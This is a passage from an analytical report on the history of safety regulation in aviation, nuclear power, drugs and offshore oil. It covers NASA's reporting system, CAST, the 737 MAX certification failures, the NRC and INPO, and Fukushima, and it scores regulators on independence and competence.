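The FAA launched a national reporting programme within five months of the crash. But pilots who reported mistakes to the FAA would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The pilots' union would not accept the FAA as the agency receiving the reports and suggested NASA instead, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. NASA does aviation research as well as space research and has no power to punish pilots. It began operating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, sixteen months after the crash.

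The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the protection works. NASA tears off the part of the form that identifies the reporter and sends it back as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and it deletes other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. It can still learn of a violation in another way, such as from radar. In that case it may record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions are met:

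- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

The FAA accepts that some people who broke a rule will escape a penalty, because otherwise it would never hear about many of these events. Radar may show that an aircraft was too low, but only the crew can explain that a chart misled them. Penalizing the pilot would also leave the chart in use.

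By April 2026 the ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent out over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Monthly reports rose from 2,568 in March 1996 to 8,846 in February 2026. The number of reports also depends on traffic and people's willingness to report, so the increase doesn't mean that flying became more dangerous. NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. They are good for finding hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are.

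NASA credits the reports with helping produce the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Britain instead made reporting of certain events compulsory, also in 1976, as Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* points out.

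### A joint team of government and industry

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years. CAST, a voluntary group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, took on the goal in 1997. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the group's method in AeroSafety World (2007).

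CAST's first team studied crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. Using ten well-documented investigation reports, it reconstructed the sequence of events in each crash and listed everything that went wrong. It then proposed 106 possible remedies and scored how well each would have worked. A second team assessed whether the remedies were affordable, technically possible and achievable without a long rule-making process. Other teams repeated this for landing accidents, loss of control, turbulence and runway collisions. By October 2007, CAST had drawn up 65 safety projects and finished 40 of them.

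CAST's own analysts estimated that the plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. Savings that large relative to the cost would explain why airlines took part willingly.

CAST is good evidence for the view of Simpson and colleagues that industry consortia were key to aviation's safety gains. But the regulator, the FAA, was also a member. It expects airlines to assess the risks that CAST identifies, and its inspectors may increase their surveillance of airlines that don't. Because the programme worked among companies that already had a strong regulator, it is much weaker evidence about what voluntary efforts can achieve without one.

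### The safety record and its causes

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures the chance that a passenger will die on a flight by dividing passenger deaths, from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, by the number of boardings. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his worldwide estimates, the latest of which he made with Jan Reig Torra.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement on the previous period |
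|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk fell about 39-fold, halving roughly every decade. The last period covers only five years, so a few crashes could change its figure considerably.

Recent death tolls have been higher than the long trend would suggest. IATA counts 394 deaths on board in 2025, compared with 244 in 2024 and a five-year average of 198. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for over 77 per cent of the 2025 deaths. The fatal accident rate is a steadier measure, and it fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. These rates are per flight and Barnett's are per boarding, so they aren't directly comparable.

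It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from regulation. Barnett suggests that technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB all contributed, but his study doesn't separate their effects. His data also begin 42 years after the Air Commerce Act, so they can't show what the early laws did.

Jet engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and jets can fly above much of the bad weather. But jets had already taken over most long routes by 1968, so the switch can explain only part of the fall since then. Aircraft type still seems to matter. In 2025 jets had 1.03 accidents per million flights and turboprops had 4.08, though some of that gap exists because turboprops fly more often to small airports with less equipment.

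The differences between countries are better evidence that institutions matter. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three tiers by safety record. In 2018–2022, the death risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the bottom tier as in the top. Airlines around the world buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so better hardware can't explain most of the gap. Training, maintenance, airports and regulators could explain it, but so could national wealth, which pays for all of them.

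CAST shows how easily one programme can get all the credit for an improvement that had several causes. Its analysts estimated in 2007 that it had removed 73 per cent of the risk of fatal accidents. They based this figure on how likely each project was to have prevented past accidents, so it is an estimate of what the projects should achieve. The FAA reports that the actual fatality risk fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008, and it credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the whole 83 per cent to CAST's projects. Some of the fall may also have been a return to normal after the unusually bad mid-1990s.

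Technology and regulation are also difficult to separate in principle. The terrain warning device, for example, is a navigation technology that engineers invented, investigators recommended and the FAA made compulsory. Without the rule, some airlines would have bought it anyway and others would have waited. Regulation probably led airlines to adopt many such improvements sooner, as the 1852 Act seems to have done for steamboats.

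American aviation therefore gets a cautious 2 for its effect on harm, on the scale used for the steamboat laws. Worldwide risk fell by a factor of almost three between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, faster than in the decades before, after CAST had started work and other countries had copied some of its projects. A score of 3 would require ruling out the main rival causes, such as the newer aircraft that entered service in the same years.

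### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like older 737s, repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

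The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve most of the certification work. It kept approval of some plans at first but later delegated many of these, including the work on MCAS. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

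Investigators in several countries criticised the reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about pilots. The Indonesian investigators also found faults in the airline's maintenance and the crew's response. Congressional inquiries criticised the FAA for what Hürriyet Daily News' *FAA permits Boeing to boost production on 737 MAX* describes as an "overly cozy relationship" with Boeing. They also found that after the first crash, FAA analysts had estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

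On the scale from 0 to 3, independence in certification fell from 2 to 1 because the manufacturer controlled much of what the regulator saw. Competence also fell, since FAA engineers did not understand a system that could crash the aircraft. Legal authority stayed at 3 because the FAA could have refused the certificate at any time.

Fatality statistics give little warning of a decline like this. The worldwide death risk for 2018–2022 was the lowest in Barnett's series, even with both crashes included. The two safer tiers of countries had 153 passenger deaths between them in those years, a total that excludes both crashes because Indonesia and Ethiopia belong to neither tier. The deaths caused by an American certification failure were therefore counted in the figures for other countries' airlines.

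In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now review the assumptions behind a novel and critical feature before it delegates work on that feature. Manufacturers must disclose systems such as MCAS, and the FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The law also makes it an offence for managers to pressure those employees improperly. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports that the law also increased the requirements for documenting safety assessments and studying how pilots behave.

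The law did not prevent the next failure. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the four bolts that held the panel, and it faulted both Boeing's oversight and the FAA's. An investigator in the same department as the FAA might have found it harder to criticize the FAA.

The FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume final airworthiness sign-off for some aircraft, a power the company had lost for the MAX in 2019, as The Independent's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* reports. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October. The Spokesman-Review's *After months of limits, FAA allows Boeing to increase Max production* describes six measures that Boeing and the FAA track before such decisions, including workers' proficiency and shortages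 at suppliers. A month before the increase, Boeing's chief executive said the company was still struggling with one of them, the hours spent redoing work.

In August 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest version. FAA (2026) states that the agency's own staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew warnings. The agency also required a redesign of the engine's anti-ice system, which could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. It certified the larger MAX 10 on 20 October, after more than 2,000 hours of test flights. Military & Aerospace Electronics calls the MAX 10 the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, although in 2022 Congress had exempted both versions from one of the law's requirements on cockpit alerts in return for other safety improvements.

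Boeing unveiled the MAX 10 in 2017, and KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the company expects the first deliveries in 2027. The long delay and the design changes are fairly good evidence that the FAA has regained some independence. They are weaker evidence of its competence, because the new checks will have to catch defects that nobody is already looking for.

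## Nuclear power: regulation before commerce, reform after accidents

Nuclear power had a safety authority before it had an industry because it began as a weapons programme. In 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress gave the federal government a near monopoly on the technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. Private companies could not build reactors.

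The table below counts from December 1957, when Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, began to supply electricity.

| Milestone | Date | What prompted it | Years from December 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, creating the AEC | August 1946 | Military control of the atom | −11 |
| Second Atomic Energy Act | August 1954 | Competition with Britain and the Soviet Union | −3 |
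| Price-Anderson Act | 1957 | Companies' fear of unlimited liability | 0 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | January 1975 | Distrust of the AEC, and the energy crisis | 17 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | December 1979 | Three Mile Island | 22 |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | May 1989 | Chernobyl | 31 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety takes effect | October 1996 | Chernobyl | 39 |

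In US nuclear power, the first statute came before the first commercial use, so a forecaster who measures the time from commercial use to statute gets a negative number. But it took about two more decades for the country to get a nuclear regulator with no duty to promote the industry, and for plant operators to learn systematically from each other's mistakes.

### A commission with two jobs

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation, while the commission went on making nuclear weapons. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, explains that officials hurried because they feared the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian reactors and because they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses; any shortage of electricity had little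 to do with it. The utilities were less eager, since reactors were expensive and nobody expected quick profits.

The AEC therefore tried to write rules that would keep people safe without discouraging companies. A company needed a permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it. The AEC would issue the building permit on "reasonable assurance" of safety and leave some technical questions for later. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviewed each application.

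In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a much less familiar type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The panel found too little evidence that it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC kept this warning to itself. While its staff were still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners approved the permit that August by three votes to one, on the condition that the group settle the safety questions before operating the plant. In 1966 some of the fuel in the reactor, Enrico Fermi 1, melted.

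After the dispute over the permit, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked its staff whether to split the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between separate agencies. The staff advised against a split, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have difficulty recruiting qualified people. The steamboat Act of 1838 had run into a similar shortage.

The AEC does not fit the 0-to-3 scale well. For independence, 1 is a fairer score than 2. Operators neither chose nor paid the commission, which suggests a 2, but Congress was pressing it to get reactors built, so it had its own reasons to go easy on applicants.

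### Who pays for an accident

Insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but a serious accident might cost much more. A study for the AEC in March 1957 put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to private insurance and capped the industry's liability at the combined total. The AEC had at first opposed a fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage, and Walker calls the figure rather arbitrary. The Act ensured that there would be money for victims, and without it there might have been no private industry to regulate. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that capping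 liability doesn't limit the harm itself. A company has less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents if somebody else will pay for most of the damage.

The same Act required the expert panel to publish its reports on licence applications and required public hearings on every application. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them to get the insurance. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share of the cover with a charge that every reactor owner would have to pay after a serious accident at any plant. This gave each company a direct financial stake in how safely the others operated.

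### Why Congress broke up the AEC

American utilities bought four nuclear plants in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers were soon designing 1,000-megawatt reactors, although nobody had operated one larger than about 200 megawatts. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its caseload by about 600 per cent.

Larger reactors also made the containment, the strong building around a reactor, a less certain safeguard. Engineers had relied on it to hold the radioactivity if the fuel melted. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it will melt if the cooling water escapes and nothing replaces it. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core in a large reactor might break through the containment. Safety then depended much more on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at full scale.

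In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let its water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90 per cent of the coolant flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was so unlike a real reactor that the result didn't prove real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it rushed to issue interim standards. The results came out anyway, and the public hearings on emergency cooling that followed took 135 days.

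President Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency because he wanted faster licensing during the energy crisis. Critics of the AEC also wanted a separate agency, but for safety reasons. President Ford signed the law creating the NRC on 11 October 1974, and the agency opened on 19 January 1975 (Boyle and Wellock, 2025, *Atomic fission*). A different agency took over energy research and development. The United States separated promotion from regulation about twenty years after the 1954 Act combined them, and before any American reactor had caused a public disaster.

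### Britain after the Windscale fire

Britain set up a separate inspectorate much sooner, after an accident at a military site. The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for bombs. On 10 October 1957 workers found fuel burning in one of them. They put the fire out the next day by using water and cutting off the air, but radioactive iodine had already escaped, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

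The UK Atomic Energy Authority both owned the reactors and judged their safety. Sir William Penney, who led the first inquiry into the 1957 Windscale fire, was one of its senior officials. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld Penney's full report, and the public could not read it until the late 1980s.

Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959, and a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate began work the following year, less than four years after Calder Hall, next to Windscale, had started supplying power to the national grid. But the inspectorate belonged to the Ministry of Power, which was also responsible for the nuclear building programme. The law also exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's sites, so the inspectorate had no power over Windscale, where the fire had happened. The inspectorate left the energy ministry in 1975, when it joined the new Health and Safety Executive.

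### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Regulators had long asked whether a plant could survive particular accidents, such as the sudden break of its largest pipe. Probabilistic risk assessment instead estimates the frequency of accidents by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to them.

An event tree is a diagram that starts with one fault and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. In a hypothetical plant, a serious leak occurs once in every 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the core melts, the containment fails one time in ten.

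| Cooling | Containment | Calculation | Frequency per reactor per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Repairs |
| Fails | Holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 | Melted core, little release |
| Fails | Fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 | Melted core, large release |

The last two rows end with the core melting, and their frequencies add up to 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. A real assessment repeats this for many starting faults and adds up the results. Engineers use a fault tree to estimate the chance that each system will fail, working backwards from the failure to the broken valves, dead batteries and human mistakes that could cause it.

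The hardest part is spotting failures that are not independent. Suppose the invented plant has two cooling pumps and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together one time in 100, as in the table. But if a shared fault also knocks out both pumps one time in 20, the cooling fails about six times in 100, and the core melts about once in 17,000 years. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama caused a shared fault of this kind when he checked for air leaks with a lighted candle and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems meant to back each other up.

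### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In October 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the AEC had commissioned three years earlier from Norman Rasmussen of MIT. The NRC calls it the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of roughly one in 3,300. Its summary compared nuclear accidents with fires, dam failures, plane crashes and hurricanes and concluded that the nuclear risk was very small.

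Some critics thought the study had missed many of the ways an accident could happen. Others complained that its data did not support the summary's comparisons. An NRC-appointed review group praised the method in 1978 but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the signs and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped.

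One accident can make an estimate of this kind less believable, but it can't refute it. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The chance of a melted core in that time was about 2.5 per cent at the study's central estimate and about 14 per cent at its upper bound. The accident was therefore strong evidence against the central estimate and much weaker evidence against the upper bound.

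The accident also vindicated part of the study. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, while Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The NRC now paid much more attention to both. It set new requirements for operators' training and shifts, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, and opened an office to analyse malfunctions across the industry. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had passed on the lesson, as with the near miss before the TWA crash of 1974.

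### INPO

U.S. nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, about nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, recounts its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

INPO could start quickly because the US Navy had been running reactors since the 1950s. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of his staff were Navy veterans. INPO got much of its competence from an older organisation, so forecasters should be wary of treating nine months as a normal time for building a testing body.

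Every couple of years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, test what operators know and compare the plant with the best practice they have seen elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive what to fix. At a private annual meeting, the chief executives see how their plants compare, and a bad grade is embarrassing. It can also raise the utility's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership.

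Peer pressure worked slowly at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered it to shut down. INPO then sharply criticised the company's senior management, and its top executives left in 1988. The case fits Rees's broader argument that INPO was effective partly because a regulator with legal power backed it.

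On the scale, INPO earns at least a 2 for competence but only a 1 for independence, since the operators pay for it. It keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages companies to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking the grades. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion during years of inspections.

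The industry's operating record improved greatly. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, but only one or two a year by the early 1990s. Workers' radiation dose at an average plant fell by more than half over the same decade. Plants produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s.

These are decent measures of how well people run a plant, since each sudden shutdown strains its equipment and tests its safety systems. They don't show how much of the improvement is due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and owners lose money whenever a plant stops. INPO's record supports Simpson and colleagues' view of industry bodies, with the same reservation that applies to CAST's record in aviation.

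### Chernobyl and the international bodies

On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of the reactor. It exploded, and it had no containment building to stop radioactivity from spreading across Europe. Because of a design flaw, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could make its power surge. Specialists had seen this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the Chernobyl operators did not know how dangerous it was.

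Operators from around the world founded WANO in Moscow in May 1989 to share this kind of information and review each other's plants. It resembles INPO, but no global regulator backs it, and its reviews were voluntary for many years.

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Article 8 requires an effective separation between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. Every three years, each member country must report on its safety arrangements and answer questions from the others. The latest American report is the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. A country that breaks the convention faces criticism but no penalty.

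### A captured regulator in an old industry

Japan joined the convention in the 1990s. But its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami more than 10 metres high then flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) argue in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* that this could have been foreseen. Evidence of earlier waves of that height in the area had emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, but both the operator and the safety agency ignored it. They describe the agency as captured, meaning that it served the companies it was supposed to control. Juraku and Sugawara, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that Japanese nuclear governance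 encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

An independent commission of the Japanese parliament reached a similar conclusion in 2012 and called the accident man-made. That September, Japan set up a new regulator outside the economy ministry, 18 months after the disaster and 46 years after its first commercial reactor.

Japan's record is a serious problem for any forecast that assumes safety institutions mature with age. Its nuclear industry was 45 years old, wealthy and technically advanced, and Japan could have copied the United States, which separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1975. Japan still scored no more than 1 for independence.

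The American separation is also under new strain. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) traces attempts to reform the NRC from 1979 to the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 2025. The Act told the NRC to add to its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The order called for the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June 2025 the president dismissed one of the commissioners. According to Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC*, the agency changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period of the previous four decades. Commissioners whom the president can dismiss will find it harder to refuse a project that the White House wants, even if supporters of the changes are right that slow licensing has held back a clean source of energy.

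### Have nuclear accidents become rarer?

Researchers agree that accidents per reactor have become less frequent since the early decades, but they disagree widely about the remaining risk. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compares two estimates for a world with 400 reactors: a major accident every 25 years, based on past events, and one every 2,500 years, based on plant risk assessments.

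Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, measured the cost of 216 accidents and incidents across the industry, including at fuel factories and waste stores. Accidents costing at least $20 million became much less frequent after Chernobyl, then levelled off at about three per 1,000 reactors per year. In their earlier, smaller dataset, from *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most expensive accidents became even more expensive. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 per cent of the total cost in the 2016 data.

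A forecaster asking when nuclear power became safer could therefore choose the late 1980s by counting accidents, or find no clear improvement by adding up their costs. Averages are of little help because one or two accidents account for so much of the total cost. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. In the 2015 version of their paper, they put the interval at 50 years and warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

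Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted only accidents in which a reactor core melted. They used a list of ten, counting Fukushima as one, and applied four statistical models to the same record.

| Model | Meltdowns per million reactor-years, using data to 2010 | Using data to 2011 | Effect of Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 618 | 667 | 8 per cent higher |
| Constant rate, combined with an earlier risk assessment | 407 | 439 | 8 per cent higher |
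| Rate that changes steadily over time | 10 | 32 | 3.3 times as high |
| Recent years count for more | 44 | 1,950 | 44 times as high |

The constant-rate model gives a year of operation in 1960 the same weight as one in 2010, so one more accident hardly changes the average. In the steady-trend model, the rate falls by about 11 per cent a year, or by half every six years. In the last model, a year's evidence loses about 87 per cent of its weight within a decade. After more than twenty years without a meltdown, a single new one therefore raises the model's estimated rate enormously. The increase is tenfold in the paper's abstract but 44-fold in its results.

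Five of the ten meltdowns happened before 1970, when there were few reactors, so the downward trend depends heavily on them. At least one of the five, at a small US Army prototype in Idaho in 1961, is little evidence about the safety of commercial plants. Leaving it out would lower the early meltdown rate and make the later improvement smaller.

Risk assessments give lower figures partly because they describe current plants, after decades of repairs and redesign, and partly because many leave out earthquakes, floods and other external causes. Specialists quoted in the 2015 paper defend the method on these grounds and blame the gap on its narrow use. That defence is fair, but an assessment that left out tsunamis would not have warned of the accident at Fukushima.

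The years since 2011 provide a rough test of these models. With about 400 reactors running, the constant-rate model predicts around three meltdowns between 2012 and 2023. There were none, which would have only about a 4 per cent chance of happening if that model were right. The last model predicted almost one meltdown for 2012 alone, although its estimate would fall after each year without one. The steady-trend model fits the years after 2011 best, but using the data to 2010, it put the chance of a meltdown anywhere in the world in 2011 at less than half a per cent.

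## Drugs, offshore oil, genetic engineering and private spaceflight

Governments began requiring drug makers and British oil companies to prove safety to a regulator only after people had died. Genetic engineers accepted strict rules without waiting for an accident. In private spaceflight, passengers agree in writing to take the risk, and Congress has barred most rules that would protect them.

| Industry and starting event | Milestone | What prompted it | Years from start |
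|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, from the first general drug law (June 1906) | Makers must show safety, June 1938 | Sulfanilamide deaths | 32 |
| | Makers must show effectiveness, October 1962 | Thalidomide | 56 |
| British offshore oil and gas, from the first gas ashore (March 1967) | First offshore safety statute, 1971 | Collapse of a drilling rig | 4 |
| | Safety case rules in force, May 1993 | Piper Alpha | 26 |
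| US genetic engineering, from the first joining of DNA from different organisms (October 1972) | Voluntary pause, July 1974 | Scientists' own worries | 2 |
| | Federal guidelines, June 1976 | The same worries | 4 |
| US private human spaceflight, from the first flight (June 2004) | General rules for passenger safety | Congress still bars them | More than 22 |

People sold medicines long before 1906, so the figures for drugs leave out many years in which there was no general federal law.

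### Drugs and the burden of proof

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly required honest labels, and a company could sell a new medicine without testing it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes two cases in which the Supreme Court then read the Act narrowly. In 1911 the Court held that the Act banned false statements about what a drug contained but not about what it could cure. In 1914 it held that the government could not have a food condemned without showing that an added substance might make the food harmful. Officials therefore had to find a dangerous product already on sale and prove the danger in court.

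In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and the mixture killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was able to recover most of the remaining stock because the label was false. Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which meant that it should contain alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground to seize it.

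Congress passed a new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. But a bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress since 1933, so the eight months understate how long the law took, just as the 73 days between the *Moselle* explosion and the first steamboat Act understate how long that Act took.

The thalidomide case tested the new law. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, which prevented automatic approval. In November 1961 the German maker withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to doctors.

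American drug law changed in 1962 because of the thalidomide disaster, which the American regulator had largely prevented at home. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported the thalidomide story. The main new requirement was proof of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, which would have made little difference to thalidomide because the problem was the drug's safety.

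| Law | What someone had to prove | Who had to prove it | If the agency did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | A false label or harmful contents | The government | Sales continued |
| 1938 | Safety | The maker | Sales could begin after 60 days, or up to 180 if the agency extended the period |
| 1962 | Safety and effectiveness | The maker | Sales could not begin |

The FDA applied the requirement for proof of effectiveness to drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

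The law also delayed useful drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He put the cost to patients at $250 million to $350 million a year, after subtracting what they saved by not buying drugs that didn't work. But the number of new drugs was also falling in Britain, which had no such law, so other causes probably account for some of the drop.

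The pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain and the United States and found that many useful drugs reached British patients years earlier, a gap he called the "drug lag". He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Similar drugs turned out to be safer, so Wardell may have been right about the benefits of this type of drug, but the delay also protected Americans from practolol.

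A later reform gives better evidence about the harm done by delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the loss from drugs that makers later withdrew for safety reasons was no more than about 56,000 years. Makers still had to prove safety and effectiveness, so much of the earlier harm probably came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the burden of proof. The fees do make the FDA partly dependent on the companies it judges, which puts its independence at some risk.

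### Piper Alpha and the safety case

The British offshore industry began under prescriptive rules, which specify in detail what equipment a platform must have and how the operator must maintain it. The Department of Energy enforced most of these rules while also promoting oil and gas production.

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the connecting pipelines, and the fire grew until large gas pipes burst. The disaster killed 167 men, many of whom had waited in the living quarters for instructions to evacuate.

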